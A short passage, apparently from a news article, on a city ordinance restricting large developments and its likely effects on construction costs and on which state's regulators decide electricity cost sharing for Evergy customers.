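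City Manager Mario Vasquez told the council that many other city managers had asked for copies of the ordinance. If those cities pass similar rules, developers will have fewer easy sites and may have to offer quieter buildings, better cooling or more money to get approval. That could slow construction or make it more expensive, but it probably wouldn't affect national demand much unless there were restrictions in many states.

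Electricity is the hardest problem for a city to solve with restrictions. If a developer moves from Kansas City to De Soto, Kansas, Evergy may still have to supply the same amount of power. The main change would be that Kansas regulators, not Missouri's, decide how much of the cost other customers pay.
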